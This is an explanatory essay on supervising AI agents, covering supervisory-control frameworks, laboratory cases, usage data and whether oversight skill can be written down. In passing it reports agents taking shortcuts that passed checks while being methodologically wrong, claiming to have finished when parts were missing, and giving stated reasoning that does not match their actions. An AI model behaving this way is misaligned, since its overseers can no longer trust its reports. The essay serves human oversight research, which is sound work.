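# How institutions can build and pass on skill in supervising AI agents

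## What does supervising an AI agent involve?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from a person and uses tools to act on it over many steps. A chatbot asked to merge two spreadsheets will explain how, while an agent will open the files, write and run a script, read the error message, correct the script and return a merged file. Software developers were early users of agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and people now also use agents to browse the web, edit documents and analyse scientific data. The person who assigns the task remains responsible for the result, often without having seen how the agent produced it.

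Supervision, or oversight, is the work left to the person: setting the agent's task and limits, watching its work, checking the result and stepping in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, define oversight in much the same terms. They add that an agent's user, who wants the work finished, must also catch its faults. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but a legal requirement does not explain how to do it well.

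A supervisor has the finished result and the trace, which is the record of the agent's steps, commands, tool calls and stated reasoning. Traces are often long. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, cites a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Hardly anyone can read that much for every task, so a good supervisor has to know where to look. The supervisor also cannot take the stated reasoning at face value, because it does not always match what drove the agent's actions.

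Knowing where to look seems to be partly tacit knowledge, meaning what a skilled person can do or notice but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. If experts can explain it when asked, an institution can interview them and write down the answers. Otherwise, a newcomer may need to spend a long time working beside an expert.

### From autopilots to coding agents

People supervised automatic machines long before AI agents existed. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, described the job for settings such as aircraft, power stations and undersea vehicles, where a computer handles moment-to-moment control while a person sets the goals and keeps watch. This is called supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the term to the way managers work with staff, who turn a manager's general directives into detailed actions and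 report back in summary.

Supervision is a cycle of five stages. The supervisor first plans what the machine should do and when it should stop, then teaches the computer that plan by programming it, which Sheridan and Hennessy call instructing. While the machine runs, the supervisor monitors it and makes small adjustments, and if necessary intervenes, interrupting the automatic control to stop a task, start another or handle an emergency by hand. Finally, the supervisor learns from the experience how to improve the next plan. The stages feed back into one another at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting repeat continually, an intervention soon leads back to teaching, and lessons from experience affect planning only after a long delay.

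Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, includes a step between monitoring and intervening in which the supervisor discovers that the machine has failed or finished its task. The five-stage version does not list this step separately. The step matters for teaching the job because a supervisor can watch a machine diligently and still not notice that it is failing.

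Sheridan's machines mostly carried out goals and instructions that people had specified. A coding agent decides how to reach the goal, so Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, asked whether the old scheme still describes the work of supervision. They observed 19 developers with 3 to 26 years of experience. Each brought a task from their own project, such as fixing order bugs in a trading system, and worked on it with their usual agent for about 40 minutes while thinking aloud. Afterwards, each drew a diagram of how they supervise. The researchers drafted a framework from the first eight sessions and compared it with every later one, removing one stage and adding one loop to reach a final version with seven stages.

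| Stage | What the developer does | Change from Sheridan's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets goals, limits and success criteria, often over several rounds with the agent | Takes in the first round of teaching |
| Monitor | Reads the agent's reasoning, commands and file changes as they appear | Little changed |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and turns to something else | New |
| Review | Inspects the finished work, runs tests, tries the feature out | Split off from monitoring |
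| Teach | Prompts the agent again to correct what review turned up | Now covers correction only |
| Manual Fix | Makes the correction by hand | Formerly one form of intervening |
| Update Assets | Records lessons in files that guide later tasks (optional) | Takes the place of learning |

Coding agents take instructions in ordinary language, so writing a detailed plan is already the first round of teaching. "I did planning, and the planning itself was the teaching," one participant said. The developers treated review as a separate stage from watching the agent work. One of them described it as looking for "the gap between my intent and the result". That developer's plans had never captured all of their intent, and the places where the agent had guessed showed up only at the end.

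Park and colleagues then applied the framework to Reddit discussions. They used an AI model to screen 41,757 posts made on three developer forums between May and August 2026, and selected 102 threads that discussed supervision at length. In a random 30 of these threads, they marked 366 passages about review and only 73 about monitoring. These counts reflect what people write about, which may differ from how they spend their time. They are nonetheless consistent with what 17 developers, most of them at one large technology company, told Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu in the summer of 2025 (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026). Those developers rarely watched an agent work and relied on checking afterwards. They took shortcuts when checking, such as treating code as correct once it had passed its tests.

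Some of the Reddit developers hand part of the supervising to other agents. One had models from different companies audit each other's work, reasoning that each has its own blind spots. Others have agents remove the obvious mistakes before a person reviews the work. That leaves the person to find the mistakes the agents missed, so the human share of the work may shrink without getting easier.

The change from learning to updating assets is the most relevant to how people pass on skill. By learning, Sheridan meant the supervisor's own understanding. The developers wrote their lessons into files for the agent, and one kept a running list of every mistake it made. A file is easy to give to a colleague. But the seven-stage diagram leaves out the supervisor getting better at the job, which evidently happens. One developer wrote of reading an agent's reasoning partly to learn how to direct it next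 time.

The framework also describes habits without ranking them, because Park and colleagues did not measure whether more planning or more review led to better software. An institution can therefore use the seven stages as a list of what a newcomer will have to do, but not as a guide to doing it well. Participants also saw Sheridan's diagram before being asked to draw a new one, which may have made their drawings more like it.

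### What a supervisor needs

A person can go through every stage of supervision and still miss what matters. Passi and Singh attribute this difficulty to the agent's discretion, since someone who gives an agent a goal also lets it choose how to get there. The agent can then make a plan that doesn't serve the goal or take actions that don't follow the plan. Passi and Singh name four conditions for effective supervision.

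Knowledge means realistically understanding what the agent can do, how it works and how it tends to fail. Observation means being able to see and interpret the agent's intermediate steps, assumptions and tool use as well as its output. Control means being able to direct the work, for instance by limiting which data the agent can reach or requiring approval for certain actions. Intervention means pausing, redirecting, rolling back or shutting down the agent before errors pile up. It depends heavily on the other three, partly because a supervisor must be able to tell when to step in.

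The makers of the systems that Passi and Singh examined favour intervention, and sometimes control, and neglect the other conditions. Passi and Singh suggest this is because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. Training therefore seems unable to supply all four conditions. The product and the employer determine a supervisor's permissions and the time to use them, and a course cannot shorten a 7,000-word trace. But knowledge and the ability to interpret what is observed belong to the supervisor, so a teacher or an experienced colleague might be able to pass them on.

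### Two cases from a fly laboratory

Part of the fieldwork for *The Oversight Fallacy* took place in a computational biology laboratory, where a team tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks. The team writes a task, runs agents on it under set conditions, then examines the outputs and traces to find out what happened.

One task used video of fruit flies moving while a small light switched on and off. Tracking software estimates each fly's forward speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare speeds with the light on and off. The laboratory does this by calculating each fly's average speed in each condition, then averaging across flies. The agent produced a tidy file with numbers within the team's tolerance for a correct answer, and at first the scientists believed it had succeeded.

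When they reviewed the agent's steps, they found that it had skipped the separate averages. Instead, it had picked one fly with a heavily labelled track and used its data in place of the whole group's. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed. The lead researcher, identified by the pseudonym Ryo, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

To see the fault, Ryo had to know the norm and the reason for it. Flies differ from one another, so a group made of copies of one fly cannot show whether the light affects flies in general or only that fly. On another recording, the same shortcut could easily have given a wrong number. Ryo also had to be willing to doubt a passed test. Some of the developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues took passed tests as proof, and a supervisor who did the same would have accepted the file.

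Ryo described the one-frame shift to Passi and Singh as a kind of error, and they do not tie it to a particular run. It arises in a task where the agent labels each moment of a fly's leg movement as stance (leg planted) or swing (leg in the air). The agent converts the leg tip's position in each frame into velocity, then smooths the velocity because spikes in the raw signal would make the labels flicker. It labels the leg as in stance when the velocity is below 20 and in swing when it is above 20. These labels make sense only while the fly is walking, since a grooming fly also moves its legs, so the agent must also line up a second file that marks, frame by frame, when the fly walks.

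The problem arises when data move between MATLAB, which counts from one, and Python, which counts from zero. Frame 100 in MATLAB is frame 99 in Python. If the agent does not convert the frame numbers, every label shifts to a neighbouring frame of the fly's movement, but the code still runs without an error and the plots look reasonable.

Ryo can quickly check this analysis by plotting the positions of the two leg tips. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one curve should rise as the other falls, and if it does not, something has already gone wrong. Using this check takes some knowledge of how flies walk. It will not reliably catch the one-frame shift, though, because the curves can still alternate after the labels have moved. Passi and Singh suggest such plots for monitoring an agent's method, and they probably work for larger errors, but Passi and Singh also say that a plot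 can look plausible with the shift in it. Catching the shift requires knowing that the two languages count differently and where the analysis passes data from one to the other.

Ryo was well placed to find such things because his team had designed the tasks, had a standard to compare the answers with, and read traces as part of its job. Someone supervising an agent on ordinary work often has no reference answer and much less time.

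Either fault is easy to explain once somebody has named it. "Compute per fly, then average" is a short rule, and a beginner's programming course can cover the difference between Python and MATLAB. A scientist could also put both into the agent's instructions. The laboratory team argued at length over how much of the method to spell out, since a user who has to spell out everything gains little by delegating. The next agent may also make a mistake that no one thought to warn it about, so a supervisor needs a sense of which of the many possible faults to check for. Some of that sense may be plain fact, some may be routine, such as opening the trace even when the numbers pass, and some may come only from years of handling the same kind of data. Which parts of this sense can an institution teach, and how?

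## Do people get better at it with experience?

An institution that wants better supervisors could simply give people agents and let them practise. Usage records kept by companies that make agents show that people's habits change with experience, but it is harder to tell whether their judgment improves.

### How habits change

Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions with the company's models. At the time, Claude Code asked the user's permission by default before each action, such as editing a file or running a command. Users could switch on full auto-approval, which let the agent work without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40%.

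Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests they hadn't given up on supervision. Anthropic found that users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. A new user who reviews each action before the agent takes it can refuse a bad one then, so they rarely have to stop the agent midway. An experienced user lets the agent run, watches, and steps in when something goes wrong. Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may have developed better instincts for when to step in.

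The figures are consistent with that suggestion but don't establish it, because nobody checked whether the interruptions were justified. Some will have prevented a fault, while others will have stopped sound work that the user misunderstood. The count also leaves out faults that users should have caught but didn't. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

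The interruption rate could also rise without anyone getting better at supervising. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input. A turn without pauses for approval may also run longer, which leaves more time to interrupt it. Inside Anthropic, by contrast, interventions by staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models probably explain part of the drop, but the drop still means that frequent interruption is not in itself a sign of skill.

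Anthropic compared users with different amounts of experience, so the results may also reflect weaker supervisors quitting before they became experienced. Suppose half of all new users interrupt 1% of turns and the other half interrupt 9%, for an average of 5%. If everyone in the first half quits, the average rises to 9%, even though no one's behavior has changed. The most experienced users in the data were unusual. The comparison covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out in February had averaged about five a day.

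In *Learning curves*, an Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had more successful conversations, as judged by Claude. The gap was about five percentage points, or about four when Anthropic compared people in the same country doing the same narrow kind of task with the same model. This is consistent with people learning by doing, but Anthropic cautions that early adopters may differ from later ones and that its data leave out people who signed up a year ago and have since left. The conversations were also mostly chats, where a person sees each answer before asking for the next, so the result may not carry over to supervising agents. Separating learning from selection would require following the same people over time, including those who stop.

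New users may no longer go through a stage of approving each of the agent's actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that since August 14, 2026, new sessions on several of the company's plans have started in a mode where an automated check reviews each action and blocks the risky ones. Approving step by step may not have taught people much. Users were approving 97% of these requests, although they rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. In a test with 1,053 paid participants, Anthropic replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of participants refused it. The share fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, so this kind of practice seems to wear attention down. However, participants had little to lose in the test environment, and Anthropic published the result in support of its new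 default.

### What experienced users think they have learned

Interviews show more about the judgments behind these habits. For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. About half of those surveyed answered posts on internal message channels, and the rest answered direct messages sent to 207 people across 20 teams. The answers were not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to reply.

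More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. For the rest, they used rules of thumb to decide what to hand over. They delegated tasks whose results they could check quickly, self-contained parts of a project, throwaway code whose quality mattered little, work that bored them, and simple jobs in areas they didn't know well. One person seldom used Claude for anything that would take less than ten minutes by hand. Most kept high-level design for themselves, along with decisions that depended on taste or on knowing the organisation, though they changed what they kept as the models improved.

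A newcomer could learn these rules in an afternoon, but they help more with choosing tasks than with finding faults in finished work. The rules can also conflict. An engineer who delegates a problem with Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, because they don't know Git well may struggle to check the answer. It also takes judgment to tell whether a task is easy to check, since the fruit-fly task looked easy to check until the scientists read the agent's steps.

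Some of the staff saved Claude for peripheral work outside their own field, while others preferred to use it within their field, where they could verify what it did. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a talented junior would suggest. The engineer thought only someone with experience would have seen the danger. Some colleagues worried that this kind of experience would fade as they delegated more.

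Many people described their trust as growing in stages. One compared it to Google Maps, which they had first used only for unfamiliar routes, then for the last mile of familiar ones, and finally for the daily commute. The comparison also shows why growing trust is weak evidence of growing skill. A driver who always takes the suggested route doesn't find out how long another would have taken. Similarly, months without visible trouble may mean that an agent does good work, or that nobody has noticed its mistakes.

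### Careful with code, less careful with actions

People can also be good at one part of supervision and neglect another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who were using coding agents in August and September 2026. They asked how carefully each developer reviewed the agent's code and how often they approved its actions without looking closely. These checks guard against different problems. Code can still be inspected after the agent has finished, but a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code.

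Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident, or of some worrying practice, 70% often approved actions this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than others did.

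Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly which lines of code changed, were less likely to carelessly approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and reading secret files. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve.

The survey also covered how much freedom developers gave their agents in 11 activities, such as planning, testing and security work. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between activities for only 2%. If experience taught people to match their supervision to the risk, we would expect the activity to matter more. But the categories were broad, and some tests or plans are much riskier than others. Neither factor explained the remaining 70% or so of the variation, part of which may come from individual developers adjusting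 to the task in their own ways.

All of this is self-reported, and quick approval of a familiar, harmless action is sensible. The developers who approved quickly may also have been watching the agent's output and stepping in when needed, as 57% of the whole sample said they did. That would fit Anthropic's account of experienced users, but Wu and colleagues leave it as a hypothesis for others to test.

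### Is it enough to know the field?

There is decent evidence that experience with the subject helps, and it may matter more than experience with agents. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. An AI model rated how well the user in each session seemed to understand the task. An accountant who had never programmed could be rated an expert for specifying the right reconciliation rules and catching a case that the agent's script mishandled.

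The company counted a session as a verified success if the user got what they wanted and hard evidence, such as passing tests, showed it. Novices met this standard in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher met it in 28% to 33%. In sessions that had run into trouble, the rate rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts. These figures compare sessions with similar work of similar value. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the field may provide much of the benefit.

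The ratings are partly circular, though. The model judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. Someone who supervised well would therefore look more expert for that reason alone. Passing tests is also an imperfect standard, as the fruit-fly task showed.

An experiment with teachers shows more directly that people can have the knowledge and still not use it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to grade a student's exercise. Each teacher saw five answers, already marked correct or incorrect, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some saw four correct answers, so the fair grade was 8 and the proposal was too harsh. Others saw one correct answer, so the fair grade was 2 and the proposal was too lenient.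 The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the teachers that the proposed grade came from a colleague, and told the other half that it came from an AI system. They then measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the fair one.

When the proposal was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up an average of about 1.4 points from the fair grade. The AI label widened that gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposal was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference. The teachers averaged about 20 years of experience, and Goulas and colleagues found that the effect did not vary significantly with how long they had taught. The effect seemed stronger among younger teachers and those more confident with technology, but these differences are tentative.

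The teachers didn't need deep expertise to see that four right answers out of five deserve more than half marks, so the experiment is a good test of whether people correct a visible fault but a poor test of whether they can find a hidden one. The teachers deferred even though, on average, they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade and rated the AI as less able than a human colleague.

An extra 0.3 points on a ten-point scale is a modest effect, and reviewing a single grade is much simpler than supervising an agent over many steps. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that subject expertise is enough to make someone a good supervisor. Supervisors also have to act on what they know when a machine has already given an answer.

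### When experience can be trusted

Psychologists have long disagreed about how far to trust experienced people's intuitions. Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career documenting errors in human judgment, while Gary Klein studied how experts such as fire commanders make good decisions quickly. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they tried to work out where they differed and found that they mostly agreed. They treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which something about a situation calls up a similar one from memory, often without the expert being able to say what it was.

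Experience improves people's judgment only if the environment is regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs that go with what they are trying to judge. They also need enough practice and good feedback to learn those cues. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Sick infants show early signs of infection, a nurse sees many infants, and it soon becomes clear which ones were ill. Some nurses could recognise an infection before a blood test could detect it. People who forecast political events decades ahead do not meet the first condition, because history is too irregular for them to learn from, however long they have been forecasting.

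Feeling sure of a judgment is not a useful guide to whether it is right. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he could tell how each would perform. Results from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling did not go away. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend judging an intuition by the environment and the person's history of learning in it, rather than by the person's confidence.

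Agent supervision meets the first condition fairly well. The environment doesn't have to be perfectly predictable, since people become skilled at poker. Agents also have recurring faults. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of developers said they often saw agents claim to have finished when parts were missing or broken, and 41% often saw needlessly complicated solutions. A supervisor can learn to look for both. Other faults have fewer cues, and about half of the developers found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible.

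The second condition is harder to meet. A failed test gives clear feedback within seconds, but a fault that slips through gives none, so it feels to the supervisor like another success. A supervisor who interrupts an agent also doesn't get to see whether it would have recovered by itself. Kahneman and Klein mention "wicked" environments, where people learn the wrong lessons from experience. They give the example of a doctor in the early 1900s who seemed to have a gift for sensing which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands in between, he was infecting them. A supervisor doesn't cause the agent's faults in this way, but one who accepts faulty work and never hears about it will also grow steadily more confident for bad reasons.

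Some invented numbers show how little feedback a supervisor might get. Suppose a supervisor handles 5,000 agent tasks a year, or about 20 per working day. Suppose also that 3% of the tasks contain a fault, that someone eventually discovers a third of the faults, and that there are ten equally common kinds of fault. The second column describes an agent ten times as reliable.

| In one year (invented figures) | First agent | Agent ten times as reliable |
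|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Tasks with a fault | 150 | 15 |
| Faults that someone discovers | 50 | 5 |
| Discovered faults of each kind | 5 | 0.5, or one every two years |
| Faults that no one discovers | 100 | 10 |

With the first agent, the supervisor learns of 50 faults a year, five of each kind. That might be enough to learn an obvious pattern, but probably not a subtle one. The 100 undiscovered faults look exactly like good work to the supervisor. With the more reliable agent, the supervisor learns of each kind of fault only once every two years. Real faults would not be equally common either, so the supervisor might never see the rarest kinds.

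The second supervisor has somewhat less need of the skill, because even if they caught nothing, 15 faults would get through, compared with the 100 that got past everyone in the first case. But people give more reliable agents bigger jobs. Anthropic found that the average complexity of its staff's Claude Code tasks rose between February and August 2025, while the number of human messages per session fell by a third. A rare fault in a large task may do more damage than a common one in a small task, and the person meant to catch it will have had less practice.

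Motivation also suffers when errors are rare, because reviewers spend nearly all their effort on work that turns out to be fine. In research described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon conclude that as the AI improves, an organisation must pay sharply more to keep reviewers checking consistently.

The table may even be too hopeful, because it treats each discovered fault as a lesson learned. In experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas, doctors treated fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly sorted by how well they would respond to a treatment. The doctors then saw which patients recovered but, according to Digital Health Insights, didn't notice the misclassification. In one experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, and the doctors missed that too. They did no better than the laypeople in an earlier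 study. So besides seeing the results, people may need someone to point out that the AI was wrong and how.

### When the model changes

All this assumes that the agent stays the same long enough for people to learn about it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes what can happen when it changes. A doctor works with an AI system for a year and learns that she can trust its advice about elderly patients. The developer then releases a new version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor keeps trusting its advice about them, although that is now where it is least reliable. An update can therefore improve the AI's average accuracy and still make the doctor and the AI perform worse as a team.

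The system in the example gives one recommendation at a time, and there seems to be little direct evidence on how updates affect people who supervise agents. But the same thing could easily happen to them, and new models arrive quickly. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 about three months later. In that time, the first supervisor in the invented example would get 12 or 13 lessons, barely more than one for each kind of fault, and the supervisor of the more reliable agent would get only one in total. Either of them could be relying on a sense of the agent's weaknesses formed on a model no longer in use, and might waste time checking for faults that have disappeared while overlooking new ones.

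Some of what a supervisor has learned will stay useful for longer. The numbering mismatch between MATLAB and Python, for example, is part of the subject and remains worth checking whichever model does the work. Knowledge of the agent's habits, such as which kinds of task it tends to leave half finished, may go out of date when the model is updated. After an update, a supervisor can probably keep relying on the subject knowledge, but should go back to checking the tasks that the old model always got right.

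## How much of the skill can be written down?

Supervisors learn slowly from experience, and sometimes they learn the wrong thing. An institution might therefore prefer codification, which means turning what experts know into rules, checklists, files or software that others can use. A file is easy to copy and remains after the expert leaves. But philosophers and economists have disagreed for decades about how much of a skill people can codify.

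### Why some of it may resist writing

In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that acting intelligently does not require first consulting a rule and then following it. Suppose a supervisor checks an agent's work well because she follows the rule "read the risky parts of the trace". She still needs skill to tell which parts are risky. A second rule might help, such as "a step is risky if it changes the format of the data", but she needs skill to apply that one too, because some changes of format are harmless. If skill in applying a rule always came from another rule, she would need an endless series of rules before she could start. People do start, so at some point they must apply a rule skilfully without another rule to guide them.

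This shows that some of the skill has to come from something other than rules, but not how much. Nearly every adult has the abilities needed to apply the rule "never let the agent email a password to a stranger". A training programme needs to consider whether newcomers already have the skill that a given rule depends on.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson also reject Ryle's starting point. They argued in *Knowing How* (2001) that people can act on a fact they know without first considering it, so the regress never begins. But they had in mind facts like "this is a way to ride a bicycle", which a person may only be able to grasp in the right way by riding. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that a checklist could teach the skill.

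People who supervise coding agents face something like Ryle's problem. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) did what most checklists would ask, running tests and inspecting the output. Their oversight failed because they didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and some of them misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found the defect much more often in some tasks than in others.

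The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. For example, someone can recognize a friend's face among thousands without being able to explain how. The police can help a witness describe a face by offering pictures of noses and mouths to choose from, but the witness can't explain how they match the pictures to the face. Polanyi thought that experts use the details to see the whole, and lose sight of the whole when they turn their attention to the details, as when a pianist starts thinking about her fingers and stumbles. If he was right, a supervisor who glances at a trace and feels uneasy may not be able to explain why very well.

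Codification can fail because experts can't state what they know, or because newcomers can't use the statement. Polanyi's bicycle example shows the second problem. A cyclist who begins to fall steers into the fall, and Polanyi gave a rule for how sharply. For a given lean, the curvature of the path varies inversely with the square of the speed, so at twice the speed the cyclist needs only a quarter of the curvature. The rule is written down, but nobody learns to ride from it.

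The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), sorted tacit knowledge by what stops people from making it explicit. One of his categories, relational tacit knowledge, is knowledge that people could state but haven't, because they keep it secret, take it for granted or don't realise that the listener lacks it. One scientist in *Beyond the Desk* (2026), a study of AI and physical laboratory work, explained that planning a whole experiment takes detailed knowledge of the laboratory's layout, which he had picked up by working there. A good map would probably convey much of this knowledge.

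Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Another participant's workplace considered using AI to place fragile organoids (tiny laboratory-grown tissues) under a microscope, but decided to leave the job to people. An engineer might one day describe the movement precisely enough for a robot, but a person couldn't learn to do it steadily just by reading the description.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community and changes with it. Collins contrasted balancing on a bicycle, which relies on somatic knowledge, with riding one in traffic, which requires knowing how local drivers behave, including when they will give way. People learn this by living there. The equivalent for a supervisor might be knowing what evidence colleagues in the field currently accept as adequate, or how much untidiness a team will tolerate in code it plans to throw away.

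Supervising an agent involves little manual work, so the somatic part of the skill is probably small, although it may include recognising an odd plot at a glance. How much can be written down then depends largely on how much of the rest is relational and how much is collective. An institution can write down relational knowledge if it makes the effort. It can also describe collective knowledge, but the description will go out of date, and a newcomer may need to know the community to understand it properly.

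### Or has nobody bothered?

Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray complained in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000) that economists had begun to call any unwritten knowledge tacit. They thought that such knowledge could usually be written down, but that doing so would cost more than it was worth. Someone has to develop a vocabulary or model for describing the skill, then use it to write each part down. The benefit depends on how many people will use the result and how long it will stay true.

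Cowan, David and Foray also pointed out that a group may have learned its methods from a manual that it no longer needs to open. A visitor sees no instructions in use and wrongly concludes that the group's knowledge is tacit. They called such a manual a displaced codebook. For example, nobody in a laboratory might mention that Python counts from zero, because everyone learned it from the same kind of textbook.

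AI agents change whether it is worth documenting a check. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an expert needs ten hours to write the document and that it saves each new supervisor one hour. A team that takes on two people a year will need five years to save the time spent writing it, and by then the software may have changed. But if an agent can use the same document, it may start saving time on the next task. This could lead institutions to write down, for agents, much of what they previously left to experience.

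In *Why All This Fuss about Codified and Tacit Knowledge?* (2002), Björn Johnson, Edward Lorenz and Bengt-Åke Lundvall divided knowledge into know-what, know-why, know-how and know-who. They argued that codification works much better for facts and scientific principles than for skills and relationships. People can write down part of a skill, but the written version differs from what the expert had, and a reader needs some skill to use it. They also doubted that more codification is always better.

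Cowan, David and Foray allowed that some knowledge may be impossible to articulate, though they doubted that it mattered much for economics. Their critics did not deny that costs matter. A better test of the dispute is what happened when people had good reasons to write a skill down and tried hard to do it.

### What happened when people tried

In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists built expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist by applying hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. MYCIN, developed at Stanford, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues asked outside specialists to judge treatments for ten patients with meningitis without knowing who had proposed them. The specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for five Stanford faculty members. So rules captured enough medical judgment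 to match good doctors on a narrow task.

Getting those rules out of the experts was slow. Edward Feigenbaum, one of the field's founders, called it the bottleneck. Experts couldn't simply recite what they knew, so an engineer would build a rough version from what they said, run it on a case, show them the mistakes and ask what was missing. The rules also needed constant revision. By the late 1980s, XCON, which worked out how to assemble customers' computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation, had more than 6,000 rules, and engineers were changing about half of them every year. XCON was a commercial success, so Cowan, David and Foray could fairly claim it as evidence, but their critics could answer that the company never finished writing the rules.

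Studies of surgeons give a rough measure of how much experts leave out. Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Reveal the Instructional Limitations of Experts*, filmed three experts teaching an emergency operation in which a surgeon opens an airway through the patient's neck. They compared the lessons with a full list of steps compiled from detailed interviews with six surgeons. The teachers left out an average of 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. The same experts described 44% of all the steps when recalling the procedure without prompting, and 66% after an interviewer prompted them. In an earlier study, surgeons describing a different operation from memory left out nearly 70% of the decision steps.

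These studies involved only a handful of surgeons, and the list for the airway operation had just five decision steps. The researchers built the full list from what surgeons said in interviews, so the studies can't detect knowledge that nobody can express. Some expert could state each of the missing decisions when asked properly. This suggests that an institution is likely to miss decisions if it relies on an expert's first explanation, but that better questions would help.

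Chick sexing seems at first to be strong evidence for Polanyi's view. Hatcheries want to separate male and female chicks on their first day, when the two look nearly identical. *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* (Biederman and Shiffrar, 1987) reports that experts sort 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each for less than half a second. Yet *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) notes that experts often claim to have no idea how they decide.

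Biederman and Shiffrar consulted a chick sexer with decades of experience and identified a small structure that is usually rounded in males and flat or hollow in females. They showed novices 18 pictures, including some rare and difficult types, and asked them to judge each chick's sex. They then gave the novices brief instructions on where to look and which shapes to compare. Accuracy rose from about 60% to about 84%. Experienced sexers who judged the same pictures got about 72% right.

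The novices had an easier task than professional chick sexers. They worked from a still picture with no hatchery conveyor to keep up with, whereas a professional has to hold a live bird correctly and find the structure in a fraction of a second. But the experiment shows that when an expert can't explain a judgment, someone else may be able to. A researcher who knows what kind of contrast the eye picks up easily may find the cue. It helped that chick sexers always answer the same question and that chick anatomy doesn't change, but a supervisor of AI agents has to look for many kinds of fault, some of which will change with the next model.

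Software also has unwritten knowledge. In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI coding agent programming tasks from specialised projects, and it passed 19.1% of them. Giving it all the existing code that each solution depended on raised the pass rate by about a fifth. Letting it explore the project and write summaries of what it had learned raised the rate by less than 5%.

One task involved a search system that wrapped each user's query in a set phrase before converting it into numbers. The stored documents needed the same phrase for the search to work properly, but no one had written this down anywhere in the project. The agent left the phrase out, and partly for this reason, its code failed every test, even though it ran without an error.

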